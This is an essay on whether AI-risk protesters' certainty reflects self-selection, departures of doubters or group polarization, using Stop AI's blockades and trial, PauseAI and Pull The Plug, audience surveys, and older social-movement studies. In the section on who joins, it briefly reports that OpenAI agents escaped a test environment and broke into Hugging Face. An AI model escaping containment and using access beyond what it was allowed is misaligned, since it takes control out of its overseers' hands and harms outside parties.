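# Self-selection and group polarization among people willing to break the law over AI risk

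## Who has broken the law over AI risk

Since 2024, members of a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area have sat down in front of the doors of AI companies' offices to blockade them, and have accepted arrest, because most of them think advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are trying to build systems that outdo people at most intellectual work. The activists fear that such a system might pursue aims its makers never intended and that people would be unable to stop it. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is.

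If the people most ready to break the law over AI are also the most certain of doom, their certainty may be evidence of doom, because a person who risks jail for a belief has a strong reason to check it first. But a group can also become certain regardless of the facts. People who are already sure may be the ones who join, and members who talk mostly to one another may grow surer still.

### Blockades, arrests and a trial

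Direct action is protest that tries to obstruct or disrupt its target directly, as a blockade does, and it may be legal or illegal. Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent lawbreaking meant to change a law or policy. Stop AI has carried out the best-documented civil disobedience over the risk of human extinction from AI. It is a loosely organised group from the East Bay that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded in 2024. Its members want a permanent, international ban on AI development, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. San Francisco police have arrested several of them since 2024.

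On 22 February 2025 members of the group chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices on Third Street and sat down in front of it. Police told them that they were on private property and could keep protesting from a public sidewalk a few feet away, but prosecutors said they refused to move. The police cited the protesters and had the chain cut, according to trial evidence reported in CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026).

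In early December 2025, San Francisco County Jail booked Reichstadter for allegedly violating a judge's order, issued after an earlier arrest, to stay away from OpenAI's premises (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Fortune).

Wynd Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. A former City College professor and labour organiser in her late sixties, she had taken part in the February blockade. Before the trial she said that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm. Her legal team had also subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoping he would have to testify about the dangers of AI. A court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn expected perhaps 30 days in jail if the jury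 convicted her, and said she was willing to accept the consequences.

Stuart Russell, a UC Berkeley professor who has warned about unchecked AI development for years, testified for Kaufmyn as an expert witness. Despite her necessity argument, the jury found her guilty in June 2026 on four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the business-interference count, on what Mishaan described as First Amendment grounds. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days, of which she had to serve seven because each day in jail earns two days of credit. The court also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the verdict had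 surprised her after Russell's testimony. The verdict doesn't settle any question about AI, because the jurors had to decide whether she broke the law at a doorway, and a juror who found Russell persuasive could still have convicted her.

She reported to jail in August and appears to be the first AI protester to serve a sentence after a conviction. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) called her the first to be jailed, but Reichstadter had been booked eight months earlier.

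The next arrests came on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Two protests took place outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. Former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers spoke at the first, a lawful rally against recursive self-improvement, the practice of having AI systems develop their own successors. Stop AI began the second at noon, and some of its members sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested four of them at the building owner's request, took them to a station and issued citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, for the local news site Mission Local, that Reichstadter was one of the four.

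Pho counted more than 100 demonstrators there that day, as did KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO*, citing the Guardian, puts the crowd at about three dozen at 11 a.m., and Pho found that most people had left by the afternoon.

### Protests of other kinds

By early December the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters was lawful again. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that on 2 December Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike there. He wanted the company to stop using AI to improve AI, spend its money on lobbying for a two-country AI treaty, and warn its users directly about its product, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

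Reichstadter had fasted at the same address in September 2025. "We are in an emergency," he wrote then, in a statement quoted by The San Francisco Standard (2025). He stopped after 30 days without an answer from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a parallel strike outside Google DeepMind in London. He made a narrower request, that DeepMind's chief executive promise to release no new frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to pause, according to The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development*. These strikes do not count as civil disobedience, because a person fasting on a public pavement blocks nobody's way and breaks no law, though a hunger striker may run a greater bodily risk than someone who chains a door.

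Some people have used violence rather than breaking the law openly and waiting for the police to arrive. Stop AI and PauseAI, the largest of the protest groups, both condemned the attempted firebombing of Altman's home in April 2026. In September, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) described an attack on an AI lab in which the intruders left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres.

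Many other people have broken the law near AI buildings for reasons that have little to do with extinction. *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Americans who risk arrest to keep data centres out of their communities. *Protesters Break Into Microsoft Data Center Site To Campaign Against AI* (Walker, 2026) reported in November that about 100 people had climbed into a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam and hung banners. On the day of the Anthropic arrests, police in New York detained several of about 30 protesters whose flags and complaints were about tech oligarchs, immigration enforcement, war and the environment. Counting all these people would make lawbreaking over AI look much more common among those who fear extinction than it is.

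### Three groups and their rules

PauseAI is older and much bigger than Stop AI, and it rejects lawbreaking outright. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems. Its American branch is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore. In 2024, PauseAI's leaders told reporters that they had no plans even for sit-ins or encampments. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) quotes one leader who doubted being the type to lead "a movement that isn't completely legal". Maxime Fournes, who now runs PauseAI Global, calls the road-blocking style of direct action "extremely counterproductive" because he expects it to turn the public against the whole cause.

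Stop AI accepts arrest but forbids violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of its five co-leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters even more after the attack on Altman's home because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

Pull The Plug is a London group that disrupts events. Frieda Lurken, who had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set it up around the end of 2025 to demand legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI should develop, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. In the autumn of 2026, four of its activists planned the disruption of a technology industry dinner at a London hotel. One filmed while two others unfurled a banner and shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia". This direct action was much milder than chaining a door, and the Guardian's account, reposted by the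 website Formosa Deportiva, mentions no arrests.

Few people take part in any of these groups, and the fewest take part where the legal risk is greatest. About 20 people came to Stop AI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and about 20 to the one after her sentence. Pull The Plug has about 300 members, most of them between 20 and 40 years old, a figure that srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* also credits to the Guardian. PauseAI, a lawful group, has branches in 17 countries. In the week of September 2026 when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, 681 people signed up to volunteer for PauseAI. That is more than thirty times Stop AI's usual turnout, though many of them may never have turned up to anything.

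Even PauseAI is small for a protest movement. In February 2026, it organised a London march with Pull The Plug and others that drew an estimated 300 people at its peak. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. A PauseAI march in London that November drew hundreds of people, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

### Are the lawbreakers the most certain?

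There is at most suggestive evidence for the opening question's assumption that people willing to break the law over AI risk tend to be certain of doom. Stop AI's members say that AI will *likely* lead to extinction, while the marchers whom Yeni Şafak quoted in November spoke mostly of what it "could" do. These are only a handful of remarks to reporters, so the difference in wording doesn't support a strong conclusion.

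Some of the evidence points the other way. In a 2024 documentary, Elmore, who refuses any involvement in lawbreaking, holds a sign that reads "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". Fournes told the Guardian that the surge of public alarm had given him hope that "we could actually survive this situation", which suggests he had doubted it before. He objects to direct action because of its effect on the public, and he could hold that objection however afraid he was.

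*One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by PauseAI's British branch, describes Pull The Plug as a group focused on AI's existing harms. According to the Turkish news report *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*, a member who interrupted a London panel on AI said that people were frightened to hear of a 10% chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years, then spoke of data centres and drought. A 10% chance is alarming, but far from certainty. So the question applies much more to Stop AI, whose members both expect extinction and accept arrest, than to others who disrupt AI events.

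### Credence, odds, self-selection and polarization

A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 70% likely has a credence of 0.7 in rain. The claim here is usually that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, meaning that people lose control of their future for good.

The *odds* of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a credence of 90% is odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Odds are useful because evidence multiplies them. An observation that is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false triples the odds. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by 9, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11, so the last nine percentage points take more evidence than the previous forty. Going from the 10% that the London activist mentioned to 90% multiplies the odds by 81.

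*Self-selection* occurs when people with certain beliefs or traits choose to join a group, making the group unrepresentative of people outside it. For example, a poll of people queuing for a roller coaster will find very few who are afraid of heights.

*Group polarization* is the tendency of people who already lean one way on an issue to lean further that way after discussing it together. Six neighbours who each mildly dislike a building plan may strongly oppose it after an evening of discussion.

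Selection changes who is in the group, while polarization changes what its members think. Suppose that 10,000 people have thought about AI, and that 9,900 of them put the chance of extinction at 9% and the other 100 put it at 90%. The average is just under 10%. If 20 of the 100 start a protest group, the average inside it is 90%, although nobody has changed their mind. Polarization would be the cause if 20 people all started at 60%, met every week and ended the year at 80%, with nobody joining or leaving.

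Self-selection and group polarization weaken a group's certainty as evidence in different ways. That certainty supports a claim only to the extent that the group would have been less certain if the claim were false. If people joined because they were already sure, a member cannot count each of the others as a separate confirmation, since anyone who disagreed would not have joined. Her own reasons may still be as good as they were. If discussion made everyone more certain, her own confidence has risen too, and she has to ask whether she heard new arguments or only more agreement.

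Stop AI is small, which makes self-selection a more plausible explanation for it than group polarization. Suppose that one adult in 200,000 would become nearly certain of doom, and willing to go to jail over it, even if the danger were slight. A region with six million adults would still contain 30 such people, which is more than the group usually gathers on the steps of City Hall. Selection could therefore account for the whole group, but finding out whether it did would require knowing what the members believed before they joined, and reporters mostly met them afterwards.

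## Who joins direct-action groups, and why

The simplest explanation for a group like Stop AI is that its members are the people most convinced by the argument for AI risk. People who hear the argument come away with different credences, and those with the highest decide that stopping AI is worth an arrest. If this is all that happens, the members' certainty is evidence of how sure a person has to be before risking jail, but not of how dangerous AI is.

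### The threshold account

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to join a blockade, and she assigns probability *p* to AI otherwise killing everyone. She thinks the blockade does an amount of good *b* if she is right about the danger, because it makes the disaster slightly less likely, and no good if she is wrong. Either way, she suffers harm *c* from jail time, fines and a criminal record. The expected good outweighs the harm when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, so she joins if *p* is above a threshold of *c* / *b*. Her threshold is 10% if the good would be ten times as large as the harm, and 80% if it would be only 1.25 times as large.

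Whether someone joins depends on their threshold as well as their credence, though the simple explanation assumes that everyone has about the same threshold and only credence differs. A retired woman has no job to lose, which lowers *c*, and someone who has seen a blockade work in another campaign may put *b* higher. Someone who thinks blockades backfire, as Maxime Fournes of PauseAI does, has a negative *b* and wouldn't join at any credence.

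A high credence in AI catastrophe can also leave a person with less to lose. A criminal record, for example, matters less to someone who doesn't expect to have a career. According to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), Elliot Callender told a reporter a month before his hunger strike outside Anthropic that he now walks onto crosswalks while cars are still coming. He reckoned that saving about ten seconds was worth a one-in-100-million chance of being hit, though it wouldn't be if he had a lot more time left. If a collision would kill him, his sum is right for anyone who expects to live less than about 32 more years, or a billion seconds, because a one-in-100-million chance of losing that much time is an average loss of ten seconds. Callender is 22, so if he expected to reach 80, he should wait for the cars to stop.

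If how strongly people believe in AI risk determines whether they join a direct-action group, members should have been very worried before they joined, and most equally worried people should have joined too.

Some evidence suggests that the worry comes first. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI then doubled to about 100 a week, according to Formosa Deportiva, before the much larger jump in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before, joined Pull The Plug because both events had alarmed her. However, such news also draws attention to the protest groups, so some of the new volunteers may have been worried for years without knowing there was a group to join. Volunteering for PauseAI also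 doesn't involve breaking the law.

### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

Nobody seems to have surveyed people arrested over AI risk about how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes closest, but it surveyed people who had done something much easier, attending a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. The speaker, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated.

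Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models may grasp human values well because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in an anonymous survey both before and after. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. People chose one of seven probability ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of the range as the person's answer.

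Before the talk, the median credence was 50% and the mean was 50.5%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers had answered a nearly identical question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In odds, the first median is 19 times the second.

Self-selection probably explains some of this gap, since people chose to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. But the two questions also differed, because Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. A person might think that governments are 50% likely to stop the companies, that AI is safe if they do, and that extinction is 50% likely if they don't. That person would answer 50% at Harvard and 25% in the researchers' survey.

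Researchers have also become more worried since 2023. AI Impacts, the group that runs the researcher surveys, collected new answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median answer had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts had invited 19,874 people who published at leading AI venues, and about a tenth replied. It thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

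AI researchers may also be the wrong comparison for this audience. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers of any kind, while 45 worked outside universities and 13 had retired. The general public seems to be much more pessimistic than AI researchers. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). At Harvard, 57% gave a probability of 40% or higher before the talk. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because "somewhat likely" might mean 20% to one person and 60% to another, but the audience may have been closer to ordinary Americans than to AI researchers.

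Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the wording of earlier polls. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. So the people who came were more concerned than most, though they differed from the average voter by far less than a factor of 19.

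Respondents who had read a lot about AI risk did not arrive with noticeably higher credences than those who had read a little. This fits poorly with the threshold account, which says that people become very worried by hearing the argument. Only 16 of the 89 respondents had heard little or nothing of the argument before, but they seem to have arrived about as worried as the others. A survey of this size could miss a weak relationship between reading and credence, but it would probably detect a strong one.

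After the talk the median rose to 70% and the mean to 56.9%. The change in the median makes the effect look bigger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer as before, 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one, and this was enough to move the median from one range into the next. The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change |
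|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People's average confidence in their answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among the newcomers.

The study had no control group that heard a different lecture, so the results can't show how far answers would have moved after an hour-long talk by a sceptic. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if people unimpressed by the talk were more likely to skip the second, the true shift was smaller than the one measured.

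Far fewer people will join a blockade than attend a talk, because they can lose their jobs and be jailed for it, while a talk only takes an evening. Those who join may be the people with the most extreme estimates of AI risk. They may instead be people whose employers would tolerate an arrest, or whose friends are already taking part.

### Very worried people who break no law

Most people who are very worried about AI have not joined a blockade. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 1,489 researchers answered a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 26% of them put the chance at 25% or more. That is about 387 people, nearly twenty times the usual turnout at a Stop AI press conference, and it counts only the researchers who replied. Many of them probably share some of the protesters' aims. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle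 (2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

Even a much higher threshold for the probability of AI doom wouldn't explain who joins the blockades. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates, which run from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky is above 95%, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, is above 80%. Some of them count only extinction as doom, while others include permanent disempowerment. Reporters haven't named Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky or Hendrycks among the people arrested in the blockades. If everyone had the same threshold, it would have to be above 99.9% to explain why Yampolskiy hasn't joined.

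Some people who worry about AI risk have spent their careers at the companies that Stop AI blockades. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former employees of the leading AI companies in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work reduced the risk. If Nanda were arrested, he could lose the job in which he thinks he is helping, so his *c* is large. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, but even a few such people count against the idea that credence alone decides who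 joins.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the same preference for working on the inside across the whole field. People who worry about AI have mostly worked in the companies' safety teams, in government or at think tanks, and some have turned to protest only in the past two years. In his December article on the hunger strike, Pho described a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency about the danger and their openness to drastic measures.

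Fear of personal sacrifice doesn't explain the gap very well. At a San Francisco picnic for people worried about AI, Marketplace met Matthew Khoriaty, who had turned down an engineering job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year. He took an AI safety fellowship at a third of the pay, giving up more than $130,000 a year. Many people would rather spend Wynd Kaufmyn's seven days in jail than give up that much money. Joseph Miller suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run PauseAI's British branch. Both men gave up a great deal for the cause but chose lawful work, so they probably differ from Stop AI in their view of which methods work or are right.

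People with the most detailed fears about AI aren't always the most supportive of drastic acts. People who follow AI closely were quick to condemn the attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home, while many people unfamiliar with the subject cheered it on social media, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. This is weak evidence about blockades, because the attack was violent and the comments were anecdotal.

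### The volunteers who didn't go to Mississippi

Older protest movements left better records of who took part and who stayed home. For the 1964 Freedom Summer campaign, civil rights groups invited college students, most of them white northerners, to register Black voters in Mississippi. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers there in June, as the first volunteers were arriving.

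In 1986, the sociologist Doug McAdam used the volunteers' application forms to compare 720 applicants who went to Mississippi with 241 who withdrew. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before and had more and closer ties to other participants. He concluded that sharing a movement's values makes people more inclined to take part, and that their past activism and friends draw them into acting on those values.

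Applicants filled in the forms before anyone knew who would go, so their answers couldn't have been adjusted later to fit what they did. This makes McAdam's evidence much better than an interview with an activist about how she got started. But people who didn't care about civil rights wouldn't have applied, so differences in belief could do little to distinguish the applicants who went from those who didn't. McAdam's result shows that ties and experience made a large difference among people who had already said they were willing, but it leaves open how much belief mattered in getting people to apply.

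The closest equivalent for AI would be a list of people who agreed to join a Stop AI blockade and a record of who showed up. If those who stayed away were as sure of doom as those who came, then confidence in doom would not explain which of them took part.

### Activists who joined before they were convinced

Ziad Munson's work on the American anti-abortion movement suggests that many activists had no firm belief when they started. Munson, a sociologist at Lehigh University, recorded 82 activists' life histories for his book *The Making of Pro-Life Activists*, according to Christianity Today's *The Accidental Activists* (2010). The online archive Commons Library puts the number of interviews at 132, perhaps because Munson also interviewed people who had not become activists.

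Among the anti-abortion activists, 23% had supported abortion rights when they attended their first event, and 20% had been undecided. Many came because someone they knew had asked them, and they adopted the movement's beliefs after they joined in. Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization* sums up the finding as action often coming before belief. The reviewer Jon Shields noted that one in five of the activists even found their religious faith at the time they joined or afterwards.

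Munson found that people also tended to join at a turning point in their lives. The Climate Advocacy Lab, which supports climate campaigners, uses his results to argue that inviting people to do something can recruit them before they would agree with what a campaign leaflet says.

If AI protesters are like Munson's activists, some who are now certain of doom were unsure when they first turned up and became certain inside the group. The group's appeal to people who already thought doom likely couldn't then explain why the group is so certain.

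However, Munson's interviewees were recalling their earlier views, sometimes from many years before. Activists who enjoy telling their conversion stories may remember their old views as further from their present ones than they were. The figures of 23% and 20% also cover only people who stayed and became activists. Newcomers who came with a friend and remained unconvinced presumably left, so the movement may still have selected for belief through who stayed rather than who joined.

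Some evidence also suggests that belief matters more than Munson allows. *Gender, Religion, and Pro-Life Activism* (2020) analyses the answers of 3,860 Americans in national election surveys from 2010 to 2012 and describes absolutist views on abortion as a main driver of activism. The surveys cover the general public, so researchers can compare activists with everyone else, which McAdam's application forms didn't allow. But the surveys measured views and activism at about the same time, so they can't rule out Munson's explanation that people became absolutists after joining.

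Most anti-abortion activism is legal, which limits the comparison with Stop AI. Someone who is undecided about AI is unlikely to start by chaining a door shut, but she could easily go to a press conference with a friend and be ready to break the law a year later.

### Friends, practice and free time among AI protesters

The few AI protesters whose histories reporters have told look a lot like McAdam's volunteers. Guido Reichstadter, who co-founded Stop AI, was already an experienced protester. In April 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County, and that June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington protesting the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). He met his co-founder, Sam Kirchner, through PauseAI, and they bonded over an interest in civil resistance.

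Reichstadter, who was 45 when he spoke to Morgan, also said that he was still in college when he first thought very powerful AI could do serious harm. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 made his fears more concrete, but he had been aware of the danger for about two decades before he blockaded anything because of it. By the time he did, he had already taken bodily and legal risks for other causes. Those earlier campaigns are a better explanation than his worry about AI for why he protests by getting arrested, although the worry does explain why he protests outside AI companies.

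Other protesters also had earlier experience of activism. Kaufmyn was a labour organiser before she sat down outside OpenAI. Some Pull The Plug activists came from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, British climate groups that blocked roads, and one member of Emma's cell had glued herself to roads. Emma, unlike the others, was a nervous beginner, and reporters may have chosen her because that made a good story.

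Free time also matters. Sociologists use the term *biographical availability* for the absence of commitments, such as a full-time job or small children, that would make protest harder or riskier. By October 2026, Callender had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI, which few people with a full-time job could do. Kaufmyn no longer had a teaching career that a conviction could damage. Reichstadter has two children, so commitments don't stop everyone.

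The make-up of the crowds also suggests that people join through friends. According to Transformer, the protesters at a lawful march to Anthropic's office in March 2026 were mostly men and nearly all white. A likely explanation is that the organisers invited people they knew and that San Francisco's AI scene is full of white men. If the protesters had come only because they expected AI to cause extinction, white men would have to be much more likely than other people to expect it.

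In practice, the effects of friendship and credence on joining are hard to separate. A person with three friends in Stop AI is more likely to be invited, and she has also heard the case for doom many times. Her credence would be high when she joined, so a survey that day would seem to confirm the threshold account, even if she would have joined because of her friends at a lower credence.

### How much of the selection is by credence

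A rough calculation suggests that almost everyone worried enough to join a group stays out, which leaves friends, experience and free time to help explain who joins. Take the earlier example of 30 members in a region with six million adults. If joining takes a credence above 50%, and one adult in ten has one, then 600,000 people are worried enough to join and one in 20,000 of them does. If joining takes near-certainty instead, and only one adult in 1,000 is nearly certain, then 6,000 people are worried enough and one in 200 of them joins. Nobody has measured how rare near-certainty is, so either version could be closer to the truth.

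Believing that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe is probably close to a requirement for joining Stop AI, because few people would go to jail over a danger they thought remote. But the strength of that belief is a poor predictor of which worried people will join. The belief may not even be a requirement for joining Pull The Plug, since a person can shout at an Nvidia executive over jobs or drought.

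Even so, a requirement for joining is enough to make a group unrepresentative. If Stop AI's 30 members were a random draw from the 6,000 people who are nearly certain, all 30 would be nearly certain, even if friendship and free time determined which of the 6,000 joined. If some of them came as Munson's activists did, with a friend and without a settled view, more of the group's certainty comes from what happened after they joined and less from selection. An organiser could find out by giving newcomers an anonymous survey like the Harvard one at their first meeting and repeating it a year later, as long as the people who had left by then also answered.

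## How splits and departures change what a group believes

A protest group can become much surer of doom without any member changing their mind, if its doubters leave.

### Ten members and who leaves

Suppose the ten members of a group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 95 and 95%. The average is 63%. If the three lowest leave, the other seven average 77%. If the two highest leave instead, the other eight average 55%.

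The shift depends on what share of the group leaves and how far those members were from the average. When *k* of *n* members leave, the group's average moves away from theirs by *k* / (*n* − *k*) times the gap between the two averages. The three lowest members average 30%, which is 33 points below the group's average, so their exit raises it by 3/7 of 33, or about 14 points. A single departure therefore matters more in a small group. If one person at 20% leaves a group averaging 63%, the average rises by nearly 11 points in a group of five, but by less than a twentieth of a point in a group of 1,000.

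Departures can also change what a group does. If members vote for a blockade only when their credence is above 75%, four of the original ten will vote for one and lose. Once the three members with the lowest credence leave, those four are a majority of the remaining seven.

| Who leaves | Members remaining | Average credence | Votes for a blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 63% | 4 of 10 |
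| The three lowest | 7 | 77% | 4 of 7 |
| The two highest | 8 | 55% | 2 of 8 |

One departure can also cause another. Suppose members leave when they are more than 30 points below the average. Those at 20% and 30% go first, which raises the average to 72.5%. The member at 40% was only 23 points below the old average, but she is 32.5 points below the new one, so she leaves too. The average rises to 77%, and the member at 50% is close enough to stay.

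The average rises in this example only because everyone who leaves is below it. If members more than 30 points above the average also left, the two at 95% would go in the first round along with those at 20% and 30%. The other six would average 65%, and none would be far enough from that to leave. So departures make a group more certain only if doubters leave more readily than the most convinced. In a group that risks arrest they probably do, because a doubter faces the same jail time as everyone else but expects less good to come of it. The most convinced may also leave, though, if the others seem too slow or timid.

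### Evaporative cooling

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) compared such departures to a method of cooling atoms. Physicists hold a cloud of atoms in a trap whose rim is slightly too high for an average atom to get over. The fastest atoms escape, taking more than their share of the energy, and the rest get colder. In Yudkowsky's comparison, the sceptics are the fast atoms, and a group that loses them becomes more fanatical.

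Yudkowsky was trying to explain why some cults seem to believe more strongly after a prophecy fails or a scandal discredits their founder. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with what they have done or seen. Someone who has given away all her property because she thought the world was ending can't bear to admit the mistake, so she becomes more fervent. Yudkowsky pointed out that the group could become more fervent even if she didn't, because its moderate members would be the first to leave. He thought that those who remained might then also talk one another into more extreme views, which is a separate process.

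His evidence was anecdotal. The example he knew first-hand was a mailing list where a few left-wing members kept insulting the libertarians. Most of the libertarians left, most of the remaining libertarians stopped posting, and the discussion moved well to the left. Some of those who stopped posting presumably kept reading, so a view can disappear from a group's discussion while people who hold it are still members.

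*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* advises groups to wait until well after an expulsion seems justified before expelling a dissenter. Once the strongest dissenter has gone, the next one stands out, as the member at 40% did in the example above. Yudkowsky also thought an articulate member who disagrees with everything could be useful, because milder critics look reasonable by comparison. But he accepted that a group has to exclude some people to get any work done.

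### *When Prophecy Fails* and the 2025 challenge

The most famous case of belief surviving a failed prophecy comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens were sending her messages. She predicted that a great flood would strike North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and several paid observers posed as believers to join the group.

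When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, the committed members kept their faith and began trying to win converts, though they had shunned publicity before. Yudkowsky noted that one member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land, which fit his own explanation. He asked whether that was likely an average member or a relatively sceptical one.

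In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) argues that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. He used Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, which Bunk says became available in early 2025. The researchers' notes describe months of recruiting before the flood date, including vigorous efforts to persuade some visiting teenagers. Martin's followers had also sent letters to magazines and planned a book. The group broke up soon after the date passed. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy.

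The notes also suggest that the researchers caused some of what they reported. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation for it and walked out of the house. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he had come back and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin had also taken the unexplained arrival of two other newcomers as independent confirmation of her beliefs, but both were observers working for the psychologists.

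Kelly's evidence against the book is strong, but some of it can be read in other ways. Martin's remark to the magazine could be a face-saving reinterpretation rather than a recantation. Kelly found no record that her most important followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, ever formally recanted, and Martin and the Laugheads all went on believing in messages from aliens. Kelly replies that belief in aliens was common in their circle and that only the specific prophecy had failed. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025), a blog post, quotes The Debrief as reporting that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the study.

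Several other studies support at least part of Kelly's view of failed prophecies. He cites a 1962 study by Hardyck and Braden of a Pentecostal group whose members kept most of their beliefs after a predicted apocalypse did not happen, but did not start seeking converts. Balch and colleagues found in 1983 that a Baha'i group became smaller and less convinced. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whom Yudkowsky had listed among the survivors, found that failed predictions hurt their recruiting. Kelly also argues that scholars overestimate how often such groups survive because groups that have dissolved are harder to find and study, which is a form of sorting by exit in which whole groups drop out of the record.

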